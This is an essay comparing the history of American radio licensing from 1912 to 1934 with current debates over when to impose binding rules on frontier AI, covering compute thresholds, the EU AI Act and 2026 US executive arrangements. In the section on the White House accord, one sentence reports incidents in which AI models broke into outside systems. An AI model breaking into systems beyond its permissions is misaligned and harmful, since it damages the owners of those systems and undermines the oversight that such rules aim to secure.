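# Early Radio Regulation and the Timing of Binding Rules for Frontier AI

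## How American radio came under federal licensing

American radio came under federal control in stages between 1912 and 1934. The Radio Act of 1912 required a federal licence from anyone whose signals crossed a state line. Congress had not foreseen broadcasting, which began in 1920 and grew under informal arrangements between the Commerce Department and the stations. Those arrangements lost their legal basis in 1926. In 1927 Congress replaced the 1912 law with one that made every licence depend on the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". In 1934 it carried that system into the Communications Act, which is still in force, though much amended.

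Legislators now face a similar decision about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them. California has had a statute on such models since 2025, and by early December 2026 members of Congress had made three serious proposals for a federal one. Radio is a useful comparison because the sequence of events is complete and well documented. It is less certain to be a good guide, because historians and economists still disagree about what went wrong in the 1920s, and some doubt that the remedy suited the problem.

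### Interference and the supply of channels

A radio receiver plays whatever arrives on the frequency it is tuned to. If two stations both transmit on 800 kilohertz (kHz, or thousands of cycles per second), one twenty miles north of a listener and the other twenty miles south, the listener hears both at once and can follow neither. If one transmitter drifts to 801 kHz, the result is worse, because the two waves beat against each other and the loudspeaker emits a steady whistle at the difference between them, 1,000 cycles per second. Engineers call this heterodyne interference. Many transmitters of the 1920s could not hold a frequency exactly, and the whistle carried farther than the programmes did. Orestes Caldwell, one of the five members of Congress's new licensing body, the Federal Radio Commission, compared a receiving set of the previous year to "a peanut roaster with assorted whistles"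 in a speech printed in the commission's first annual report (Federal Radio Commission, 1927).

The cure is to keep stations apart, in miles or in frequency. After public hearings in the spring of 1927 the commission settled on 10 kHz between neighbouring channels as the least that would keep the whistle out of earshot. Witnesses had strongly opposed a cut to 7. The broadcasting band ran from 550 to 1,500 kHz, so the supply of channels follows from simple arithmetic:

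(1,500 − 550) ÷ 10 + 1 = 96

Six of the 96 channels belonged to Canada by agreement, which left 90, though the commission used 89 in its first report. It had to fit 732 stations on them, or about eight to a channel. Eight small stations scattered across a continent can share a frequency by day, but at night the upper atmosphere reflects radio waves back to earth, and signals travel hundreds of miles and interfere with each other. The commission reckoned that stations in the same city needed to be 50 kHz apart, because a strong local signal drowns out stations on nearby frequencies. At that spacing the entire band holds 20 stations in any one city, and New York and Chicago together had more than 100.

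The limit of 96 channels was partly physical and partly a choice that suited the sets and stations already in use. The 10 kHz spacing came from the equipment of the day, but the width of the band was a decision. Frequencies from 1,500 to 2,000 kHz would have added 50 channels, and in April 1927 the commission declined to open them to general broadcasting. It cited the inconvenience to listeners, presumably because many sets could not tune that high, and wanted to keep the space for experiments. The radio engineers and manufacturers at the hearings all opposed a wider band.

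Given that choice, the commission could not license every station. It admitted that no reshuffling could end interference unless it also removed at least 400 stations. In April 1927 Henry Bellows, another commissioner, told the League of Women Voters that nothing limits the number of newspapers, but only a small number of stations can transmit at once. A public body must therefore tell some applicants that there is no room for them, which he called "a rather appalling responsibility".

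### The events in order

- **August 1912:** Congress passes the Radio Act of 1912, with ships and amateurs chiefly in view.
- **November 1920:** Station KDKA in Pittsburgh begins regular broadcasting.
- **1922 to 1925:** Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce, holds four national radio conferences with the industry.
- **1923:** A federal appeals court rules in the Intercity case that the secretary may not refuse a licence at his own discretion.
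- **April 1926:** A federal court in Chicago rules in the Zenith case that he may not assign frequencies either.
- **February 1927:** President Coolidge signs the Radio Act of 1927.
- **March 1927:** The Federal Radio Commission meets for the first time.
- **June 1934:** President Roosevelt signs the Communications Act, and the Federal Communications Commission takes over.

Congress passed its first statute designed for broadcasting more than six years after regular broadcasts began. Meanwhile, the number of stations grew to over 500 by the end of 1922, and when the commissioners first met, there were eight stations for every channel.

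### The four parts of a binding rule

A binding rule is a requirement that the state can enforce by imposing a penalty, refusing permission or issuing an order. Radio law used all three. An unlicensed operator under the 1912 Act risked a fine of up to $500 and the loss of the apparatus, and under the 1927 Act the commission could also refuse a station its licence or order it onto another frequency. A voluntary commitment is a promise to a government that companies cannot be legally forced to keep. AI policy has begun to move from voluntary commitments to binding rules. *What is California's AI safety law?*, from Brookings, describes the state's SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of corporate promises into duties that officials can monitor and enforce. The law requires developers of the largest models to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

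A rule has at least four parts: who has authority, whom the rule covers, what it requires, and how long it lasts. Arguments about timing usually treat these as one thing that arrives early or late, but a legislature can set each part at a different time, as Congress did for radio.

In 1927, Congress fought hardest over who should hold authority over radio. Some members feared a "radio czar" in the Commerce Department, and others saw no need for a new agency. The *Radio Act of 1927* compromised by giving five commissioners the licensing power for one year, after which most of it would pass to the Secretary of Commerce. The AI bills agree more on this point. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would set up a regulator inside the Commerce Department, with a system of evaluations and a power to block dangerous models. The division of authority between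 Washington and the states is less settled. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 aimed to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By December, the three bills included a revised FRONTIER Act, and none would override stronger state laws.

The 1927 Act covered almost every private transmitter in the country, including those that amateurs ran at home. AI legislators have so far chosen much narrower coverage. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the original FRONTIER Act, said that it dealt only with "the handful of companies" at the most advanced end. California set tiers within that group, with a lighter reporting duty for frontier developers that make less than $500 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. In its findings for *California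 SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation may then be necessary.

Rules can be loose or exact. Congress told the radio commissioners to apply a standard of "public interest, convenience, or necessity" but did not define it, and Bellows asked the League of Women Voters to help define it. The commission then added exact requirements of its own, such as an order that stations keep within half a kilocycle of their assigned frequency. The pending AI bills also vary in how much they prescribe. Hashim and colleagues call FRONTIER the least prescriptive of the three, while the MONITOR Act would create a full licensing regime, requiring government approval before any advanced model could be released.

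The 1927 Act set time limits on both broadcasting licences and the commission's powers. A licence could last three years at most, the first ones ran for 60 days, and every applicant had to sign away any claim to a frequency based on earlier use. Congress did not keep to the limit on the commission's powers, extending them for another year in March 1928 and indefinitely in December 1929.

### The Collingridge dilemma and lock-in

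David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in Britain, gave the standard statement of the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that society can control a technology early on, but knows too little about its harms at that stage to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on AI governance, applies the same trade-off to AI, arguing that delay makes the risks clearer but harder to deal with.

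Radio fits the pattern very closely. Congress had a free hand in 1912 but no broadcasting to study. By 1927 it could see how broadcasting worked, but it had to accommodate 732 existing stations. The audience also grew quickly, from about 1 per cent of American households owning a receiver in 1923 to a majority by 1931.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, finds that the tension between knowledge and control is real but stronger in some cases than in others. Regulators have coped well when a technology was new but caused harm in a familiar way, as when a new factory process produced smoke whose chemistry was already understood. They have also coped well with dangerous systems run by a few competent organisations under heavy precaution, such as civil aviation. They have struggled when the harm depended on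 how people and politics responded to an invention, and when the technology was diffuse and hard to define. Early radio posed both kinds of problem. Engineers understood interference well enough to write a rule against it, but a licensing law also had to deal with broadcasting's effects on education, advertising and elections, which nobody in 1927 could predict. Frontier AI looks much more like the second problem than the first.

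Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, including keeping several technical options alive, preferring decisions that can be corrected later, and managing entrenchment before it hardens. Genus and Stirling complain that people cite the dilemma far more often than they read the remedies. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, take the dilemma as a reason to pass flexible laws early, and they offer the European Union's AI Act as a model. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, warn that prescriptive mandates for a young technology risk "freezing early assumptions into law". These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the warning applies mainly to what a rule demands. It applies much less to an early decision about who may act, which requires far less technical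 knowledge.

The part of the dilemma about acting late depends on lock-in, a term from economics. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled competition between technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. Early chance events can tip the whole market towards one technology, even if it is not the best, and ordinary taxes or subsidies may then fail to shift the market.

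Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, applied the idea to political institutions and illustrated it with an urn containing one red ball and one black. A ball is drawn at random and returned with another of the same colour, and the process is repeated. If the first draw is red, the share of red rises from 50 to 67 per cent. Once the urn holds 100 balls, evenly split, a red draw raises the share only to 50.5 per cent. The early draws, which are random, therefore largely determine where the mixture settles. Pierson thinks politics is especially prone to this because formal institutions are designed to resist change and those who hold authority can use it to increase their advantage.

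Economists disagree about what counts as lock-in. An essay on FindLaw, a legal reference site, reserves the term for cases in which people are stuck with something worse than an available alternative. A law is hard to judge by that test because it requires proof that a better arrangement was available, which is the point in dispute for the radio allocations of the 1920s. A looser definition is more useful for statutes. A rule, or the position it gives someone, is locked in when it has become hard to change even if most people would choose differently. Parts of the same law can become locked in at different speeds. A technical limit on frequency drift may be easy to revise, while a station that has built its business on a good channel will fight to keep it. Which of the four parts did radio law fix too early, too late or in the wrong form, and does the answer carry over to AI?

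## Rules written before the main use was known

Congress passed the Radio Act of 1912 to end a dispute over interference that had lasted most of a decade. Ships, shore stations, the Navy and amateurs sent Morse code at whatever wavelength and power they liked, drowning out one another's messages. In November 1911 Lieutenant Commander David Todd, who spoke for the government departments on radio, complained that a ship in distress might go unheard while a company, for publicity, sent a long invoice by wireless between two cities with a 25-cent telegraph service. Howeth (1963), in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*, adds that abuse and obscenity came to take up as much air time as legitimate messages.

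Several radio companies wanted no rules. "All that we ask is to be let alone," the National Electric Signaling Company told a House subcommittee in 1910. Two years later it called regulation premature because the technology was young and nobody could predict how it would develop. The company was right that nobody could predict this, but ships in distress needed rules before the technology matured.

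Congress responded more to accidents at sea than to the complaints. In January 1909 the liner *Republic* collided with another ship in fog off Nantucket, and its radio operator summoned help. Rescuers moved about 1,650 people off the two ships, and the *Republic* lost only six. In response, Congress passed the Radio Ship Act in June 1910, which required most ocean-going passenger ships carrying 50 or more people to have a radio with a range of 100 miles and a skilled operator. The law increased the number of transmitters on the air but did not restrict how their owners used them.

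A Senate subcommittee had already finished its work on the radio bill when the *Titanic* sank on 15 April 1912, with the loss of more than 1,500 lives. Many accounts credit the 1912 Act to the sinking, but in Howeth's judgement it only made the bill's passage certain. Eugene Chamberlain, the Commissioner of Navigation, whose bureau was to issue the licences, described the same order of events that November (Chamberlain (1912), in *Annual Report of the Commissioner of Navigation*). Radio practice had made the disaster worse, because the only operator on the *Californian*, no more than 20 miles away, had gone off duty after 16 hours. The sinking led more directly to a stronger ship law, which Congress passed in July 1912. It required two operators and four hours of back-up power.

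The Berlin radiotelegraph convention of 1906 probably mattered more. It bound its members to pass laws giving effect to its rules, including the licensing of stations. The Senate had left it unratified for more than five years. Late in 1911 the member states withdrew their invitation to the United States to the next conference, in London, and the Senate yielded and ratified the convention on 3 April 1912, twelve days before the *Titanic* sank. Ratification obliged Congress to legislate. The United States also influenced the international rules, as its delegates proposed most of the new safety rules that the London conference adopted that summer.

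By 1912, Congress had years of evidence about telegraphy at sea, so it was not early in regulating the problem it was trying to solve. John Bottomley, who had represented the Marconi company against the bill, conceded a few months later that the law had made the ocean lanes safer.

### What the 1912 Act fixed

The Act divided users by wavelength. Dividing 300,000 by the wavelength in metres gives the frequency in kilohertz, so long waves have low frequencies. Long waves follow the curve of the earth better and travel farther, which made them the most valuable. *Building the Broadcast Band* (White, 2008) describes the division as follows.

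| Main users | Wavelength | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Large commercial stations, including those spanning oceans | Over 1,600 metres | Below 187.5 kHz |
| Government | 600 to 1,600 metres | 187.5 to 500 kHz |
| Ships and commercial stations with a shorter range | 200 to 600 metres | 500 to 1,500 kHz |
| Amateurs | 200 metres | 1,500 kHz |

Distress calls took priority over all other messages, and any station that heard one had to stop sending unless it was helping the ship. In busy ports, a commercial station that interfered with the Navy had to stay silent for the first fifteen minutes of each hour.

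The 200-metre waves given to amateurs proved useful, although engineers had thought them so nearly useless that the amateurs seemed to have received next to nothing. By 1922 the country had about 17,000 licensed amateurs, and some were reaching such long distances on so little power that the Navy began to study their work. Rear Admiral Stanford Hooper recalled that officers had until then considered the results too freakish to rely on (Hooper (1952), in *History of Naval Radio*).

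Congress deliberately wrote these rules into the statute and left few to officials. Chamberlain called this the one essential difference from other recent legislation. The Senate subcommittee had rejected two earlier bills partly because they gave the executive departments undesirable powers and the armed forces too many privileges. Chamberlain, who had to administer the law, was content with it and reported that exact rules had mostly helped his preparations.

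### Why broadcasting did not fit

Nearly everyone who worked on *An Act to regulate radio communication* (1912) pictured a message passing from one known station to another. The Act defined radio as electrical communication with no wire connecting "the points from and at which" people send and receive signals. This definition covered broadcasters, so they needed a licence, but the rules for licensed stations caused difficulty.

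The Commerce Department's first regulations divided land stations into eight classes, none of them for broadcasting. Early broadcasters used experimental, amateur or training-school licences instead. The electrical manufacturer Westinghouse obtained a licence for KDKA, its Pittsburgh station, on 27 October 1920 to exchange telegraph messages between company facilities. *United States Pioneer Broadcast Service Stations* (White 2026) reports that KDKA broadcast the election returns six days later under a temporary amateur call sign.

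The rules on sharing wavelengths were also written for short messages. Two telegraph stations can use the same wavelength by taking turns, and a quarter of an hour's silence does little harm. A concert occupies the wavelength all evening, when every other station also needs it. The Act let each station name its own normal wavelength outside the government band and use others as well. This suits trained operators, who can arrange to switch wavelengths if one is busy. But listeners at home need to find a station on the same wavelength every night, and if a new station chooses that wavelength too, it spoils the reception of both.

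Another regulation required stations to use the least energy needed "to carry out any communication desired". An engineer can calculate that minimum for a message to a ship 100 miles away. But a broadcaster wants to reach whoever is listening, and more power brings more listeners, so the rule sets no real limit. The secrecy rule also fitted broadcasting poorly, because a broadcast is meant for everybody and the rule forbade operators to reveal a message to anyone but the person it was meant for.

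Most seriously, the Act gave no basis for choosing between applicants. White describes licensing in the early 1920s as little more than registration. An applicant needed equipment, American citizenship and a qualified operator. In December 1921 the department recognised broadcasting as a service within a class meant for companies' private messages, and put all news and entertainment on one wavelength, 360 metres. The number of stations authorised to use it rose from 65 to 524 in the year to March 1923. Stations had to agree among themselves when each would transmit, and in a few cities two stations failed to agree and broadcast over each other.

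By then officials had reversed the original view of what radio was for. Herbert Hoover told the industry in February 1922 that using radio telephones for calls between individuals was "perfectly hopeless", because ten million callers could never find one another. He said the government would have to suppress or severely limit such calls. In *Radio Gets A Policeman*, Hoover later called the 1912 law "a very weak rudder".

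### Two kinds of early error

Congress had misdescribed the activity it was regulating. It had also given the official in charge too little discretion to cope when that description proved wrong.

The misdescription alone might have done limited harm, since the department repaired part of it in 1921 by amending its own regulations. But no regulation could give the secretary the discretion that the statute lacked, because the courts held in 1923 and 1926 that he could neither refuse a licence nor assign frequencies. It is doubtful that better foresight would have helped, since the senators who objected to executive power in 1912 might have objected just as strongly had they known that broadcasting was coming. Still, the mistakes made each other worse, because the more detail legislators write into a statute, the more it depends on their understanding of the activity.

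Britain is a useful test because it made the first mistake but not the second. Parliament passed the Wireless Telegraphy Act in 1904, when it had even less reason than Congress to expect broadcasting, and the title shows that it had telegraphy in mind. But the Act required a Post Office licence for every transmitter and receiver and let the Post Office set most of the conditions. One limit on that power was that applicants who proved they wanted a licence only for experiments were entitled to one free of rent or royalty. Ministers were still promising to preserve that limit in Hansard (1925).

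When the Marconi company began broadcasting in 1920, critics complained that entertainment was a frivolous and dangerous use of a medium meant for commerce and navigation. The authorities banned it for a time, which they could do without a new law. In July 1922, according to Hansard's *Wireless Broadcasting*, a member of Parliament asked the Postmaster-General under what statutory authority he licensed broadcasting. The minister cited the 1904 Act and added that he had not yet settled the conditions. Later that year, after negotiations with the manufacturers and the armed forces, a single consortium of manufacturers formed the British Broadcasting Company, the forerunner of the BBC.

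Britain thus avoided the American legal breakdown, although its statute was older and reflected no better understanding of radio. The comparison is imperfect because the Post Office already ran the country's telegraphs and telephones and was used to exercising control in a way the Commerce Department was not. Still, it suggests that a law can work despite describing a technology poorly if officials have room to act.

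The economist Ronald Coase, who wrote the standard study of Britain's broadcasting monopoly, argued that the Post Office adopted it to solve a problem of civil service administration, and that the case for monopoly as better for listeners came later (Coase (1950), in *British Broadcasting*). The Act was drafted without considering how broadcasting should be organised. If Coase is right, the discretion it left let officials decide that largely for their own convenience. The BBC kept its legal monopoly of domestic radio for half a century.

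### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021 as a kind of product-safety law. A developer's duties depended on the system's purpose. Software for screening job applicants or scoring credit counted as high-risk, while a spam filter did not. A model that can do all of these things has no single purpose, so it had no obvious place in the draft. Similarly, the licence classes of 1912 had no place for a station that transmitted to no one in particular.

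European legislators noticed the gap before the text was final. The Council, where the member governments negotiate, began to address general-purpose AI in its drafts in late 2021 and gave it a separate title in its position of December 2022, the week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for what it called foundation models. That December, Parliament and the Council agreed on the final version after a hard argument over how much to leave to codes of practice. The Act now puts basic duties on all providers of general-purpose models. Providers whose models pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

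The slow procedure helped here, because the Commission's original proposal had no rules for the models that soon dominated the field. But the final wording has also become dated. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that the Act regulates "models", which was reasonable at the time, but more of the risk may now come from the systems and agents that developers build around them. The accompanying code of practice tries to address this.

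### What compute thresholds measure

To decide which models pose systemic risk, the Act relies partly on a compute threshold. This is a count of the arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform while training a model. Engineers usually estimate it with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words on which it trains. The computer performs about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Caputo puts the training data of leading models at around 15 trillion tokens. At that figure a model reaches 10²⁵ operations when it has

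10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 15 trillion) ≈ 110 billion parameters

and it reaches 10²⁶ at about 1.1 trillion. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵. President Biden's executive order of 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶, which lapsed when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and California uses the same figure in SB 53.

These numbers are practical to use. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, and few companies can afford the chips and electricity for a very large training run, so regulators know where to look. For several years the total also indicated fairly well what a model could do, because performance improved predictably as developers scaled up pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text.

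Then developers found other ways to improve their models. To make a reasoning model, a developer takes a pretrained model, trains it further by reinforcement learning to work through problems, and lets it use more computation on each answer. The computation it uses while answering is not training, so it does not count towards the threshold. The further training counts only if the law includes it. California's definition expressly does, while Caputo thinks the EU's phrase about cumulative training compute would have to be read very broadly to cover it. Dean Ball, then a fellow at the Mercatus Center, a pro-market research centre, says that many thresholds written before reasoning models appeared would have missed them, although they were plainly at the frontier (Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*).

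Caputo wrote in early 2025, after reports that several companies were disappointed by their largest pretraining runs. He acknowledged that others disputed whether pretraining was reaching its limits. His objection to the thresholds holds even if larger training runs keep improving models, because the thresholds leave out gains a developer makes by other means.

Training also becomes more efficient. Ball estimates that algorithms improve by about 400 per cent a year. If that means a fourfold gain, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 2.5 × 10²⁵ in a year and fall below the EU's threshold after about 20 months. Ball's main worry is that, as the frontier advances, smaller firms will train models that are above the threshold but nowhere near the most capable, and may struggle to comply. A fixed threshold can therefore exclude dangerous models while covering ordinary ones.

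### Whether a power to update is enough

Legislators have tried to guard against this. Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to update the criteria as the technology changes. California is more cautious. From 2027, a state department must recommend changes to the definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

The 1912 Act had similar provisions. The secretary could change the limits of the reserved wavelengths to match an international agreement, waive the technical rules where no interference could result, and issue temporary licences for experiments on any wavelength. These powers were of little use in regulating broadcasting because none of them let the secretary refuse an applicant when there was no room.

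A power to update a threshold can fix a wrong number only if legislators chose the right quantity to measure. The Commission can raise or lower the 10²⁵ threshold for training computation, but no training threshold will track a capability that comes from computation done while the model is answering.

The Commission can also decide that a particular model poses systemic risk whatever its training compute, which is a stronger power and closer to the Post Office's. Caputo still expects the compute threshold to matter more in practice than this arrangement suggests, because the EU's AI Office has limited staff and needs a cutoff to decide which models to examine. Designating models one by one is manageable while a few well-known companies make all the leading ones, but he expects that to change if developers no longer need enormous pretraining runs.

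Ball proposes regulating the company rather than the model, including its internal models and research practices, because developers now alter their models almost weekly and future models may learn continuously. This approach would still have worked after the move from pretraining to reasoning. It would work less well if, as Caputo expects, many more companies reach the frontier by different routes, because the law would still need a test to identify them.

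Under either proposal, someone must still decide what the law covers when its definitions fail. The Commerce Department lacked that power in the 1920s, while the Post Office had both that power and the power to decide who could broadcast at all. A legislature could delegate the first power early and keep the second for itself.

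## Voluntary agreements and regulation without a statute

Between 1922 and 1926 Herbert Hoover exercised much of the power that the 1912 Act had withheld from the Secretary of Commerce. He assigned frequencies, divided the week between stations that had to share a frequency, limited how strongly they could transmit, and eventually turned new applicants away. Nearly all stations and applicants complied, even after the Intercity ruling of 1923. In 2026 the American government has dealt with frontier AI companies in a similar way, making requests that companies mostly agree to, although Congress has passed no law for the purpose.

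### How Hoover ran radio by agreement

When Hoover opened the first radio conference in February 1922, nearly every broadcaster used the same wavelength, 360 metres. He remarked that radio was one of the few fields he knew in which everyone concerned wanted more regulation. The delegates asked Congress to give the secretary of commerce legal control over stations. The House passed a bill in January 1923, but the Senate never voted on it. In March Hoover called a second conference to find a plan he could carry out under existing law.

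The delegates proposed to spread broadcasters over a band from 550 to 1,350 kHz, enough for 81 channels spaced 10 kHz apart. Powerful stations would have the lower frequencies and, as far as possible, a channel to themselves within their region. Smaller ones would share the higher frequencies, and existing stations could stay on 360 metres. The department put the plan into effect in May, within two months of the conference. After the third conference, in October 1924, it extended the band to 1,500 kHz, creating the 96 channels that the Federal Radio Commission later took over.

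Where a city had more stations than channels, the department put several on one frequency and had them divide the hours. By November 1925 this method had reached its limit. There were almost 600 stations, another 175 applicants were waiting, and every channel was in use. The fourth conference opposed widening the band again or dividing the hours further, and it asked Congress for a law. In the meantime Hoover stopped licensing new stations.

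Stations had good reasons to cooperate. A broadcaster gains more from a clear channel than from the freedom to change frequency, as long as other stations also keep to their assigned frequencies. The conferences also let the industry help write the rules, and the department published each station's allotment. But stations with poor allotments gained less from the arrangement, and applicants without one gained nothing.

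Hoover later recalled that the success of the voluntary system had made legislation harder to pass, because members of the congressional committees kept asking why a law was needed when the system was working. His account flatters a system he had built and omits other causes of delay. Congress was divided over who should have the power to regulate radio. In December 1924 Hoover himself asked the House to postpone a full radio law while the technology was changing so fast, and to pass a short bill confirming his authority over frequencies, transmitting power and hours of operation. Congress did not pass that bill either, and the courts later found that he lacked this authority.

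### Three decisions that ended the system

The Intercity company sent telegraph messages by radio between New York and other cities. Its last licence ran out in November 1921, and Hoover refused to issue a new one because he could find no wavelength on which the company would not interfere with government and private stations. The company asked a court in Washington for a writ of mandamus, which orders an official to perform a duty. Courts do not issue such writs where the law leaves the decision to the official's judgement, so the court had to decide whether the law left licensing to Hoover's judgement.

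*Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co* (1923) held that Herbert Hoover, the secretary of commerce, had no power to refuse a licence. The judges relied partly on the chairman of the Senate commerce committee, who had told colleagues that issuing a licence on application was "compulsory" for the secretary. Congress had meant to reduce interference but had not promised to prevent it. Hoover could still choose the wavelength that he thought would cause the least interference.

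Hoover based the 1923 plan on his remaining power to assign frequencies. Even if he had to license everyone, he could still offer a late applicant a crowded channel and a few spare hours. He also appealed to the Supreme Court, which dismissed the case as moot in 1924 without ruling on his powers.

The Zenith Radio Corporation, a Chicago manufacturer of receivers, had one of the worst allotments. Its station WJAZ could use 930 kHz for two hours on Thursday nights, and only if General Electric did not want the time for its Denver station. Around the turn of 1926 Zenith moved without permission to 910 kHz, a channel that the United States had left to Canada, and broadcast at hours its licence did not allow, so the government prosecuted the company.

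In *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (1926) the federal court in Chicago acquitted the company. The 1912 Act made a licence subject to the regulations printed in the Act and gave the secretary no general power to add more. One regulation let him set conditions on wavelength, but only for private stations that neither did business by radio nor experimented in connection with making radio equipment. The judge added that a criminal law must be clear about what it forbids, and that an official cannot make lawful conduct a crime by writing a condition into a licence. The decision took away Hoover's power to choose frequencies, which the Intercity court had left him, and with it his control over hours.

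A trial court in Illinois could not bind the rest of the country, and its ruling conflicted with that of the appeals court in Washington. The government could not appeal against an acquittal, so Hoover asked the Justice Department which view was right. On 8 July 1926 William Donovan, the Acting Attorney General, sided with Zenith, advising that the secretary could not assign channels, fix hours, limit power or issue licences for a limited period. His opinion applied the ruling in one station's case to the whole department. Broadcasters still needed a licence, but they could get one just by applying and could largely ignore its terms. The next day Hoover gave up assigning frequencies and urged stations to regulate themselves. The interference that followed became the main argument for the 1927 Act.

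The system had been legally weak throughout, but it worked for three years after Intercity because no station with a grievance was willing to challenge what remained of its legal basis.

### The American AI arrangements of 2026

The Trump administration took office opposed to AI regulation, but it began supervising the leading developers after April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In May, sources at the leading companies said the companies were cooperating with the White House. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), one reason was to avoid "more draconian steps". Broadcasters in 1923 had less to fear, because Hoover had no harsher measures available.

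On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides this with the help of classified tests of hacking ability. The developer can then let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order also states that these provisions do not authorize mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part or the review is too short to find the risks.

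Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter imposing binding controls on its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter required a licence before any foreign person could use them, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic withdrew both models from public use. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), a set of applications for government records, states that the department first restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of partners it did not name, then lifted the controls on 30 June.

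OpenAI had meanwhile planned an open launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, after telling the government which partners were taking part. It said publicly that it was limiting the release at the government's request. In early July the administration approved a broad launch.

The role of Gold Eagle, a programme set up under the June order, is disputed. In its 14 July announcement, the White House (2026) described it as a clearinghouse that collects reports of software flaws and coordinates repairs under existing legal powers. Within days CNBC reported that the programme would also decide which partners could use new models, a claim Quartz (2026) attributes to a person familiar with the matter. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, adds that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed approval for their lists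 of partners, while the White House still called participation voluntary. These reports rest on unnamed sources, and the official announcement mentions no such power. But OpenAI's on-the-record statement in June shows that the government was already influencing who received a model first.

Officials finished the testing framework by 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Three people familiar with the policy said it would not apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and outsiders did not know which models it covered, among other things (Conner,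 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. It followed a series of incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems. The companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", and also notes a vague reference to future laws or regulations. The White House announced no means of enforcement.

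The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the signatories, with SpaceX now replacing xAI, agreed on some with the administration. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

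### "Voluntary" or de facto licensing

The White House's description is correct about the order and the accord. No statute requires developers to submit models for testing, and the order sets no penalty for refusing. Critics respond that the arrangement amounts to de facto licensing, in which the government controls who may release or use a model even though no law requires its permission.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, makes the fullest version of this charge in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It argues that several steps together created a licensing regime, though none did so alone. In its account, the government's request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 carried an implied threat, because OpenAI knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. Some on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What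 Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as a de facto system of involuntary approval, and treats the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

The critics' description is more accurate for June and July. The letter to Anthropic imposed an actual licence requirement, and OpenAI changed its launch at the government's request and waited for clearance. Events since then are harder to judge because the framework is secret, and outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has ever refused a request or what happened if one did. The critics' charge fits the accord less well, because the accord commits companies to checks on themselves and gives officials no power to hold back a model.

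Not all the critics want the government to have less power. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and access to the courts. It also fears that officials who choose partners in secret could give one political party early access to a new model and deny it to the other. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but secrecy makes it hard to rule out.

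### What an AI counterpart of Zenith would look like

Zenith risked little by testing Hoover's authority, because the penalties under the 1912 Act were modest, and the government's decision to prosecute ensured that a judge would rule on the law. An AI developer that released a model after officials had asked it to wait would break no rule and face no penalty under the framework, so the government would have nothing to prosecute and a court would have no order to strike down. In this respect, a request is more secure than Hoover's assignments, which he wrote into licences and had to defend.

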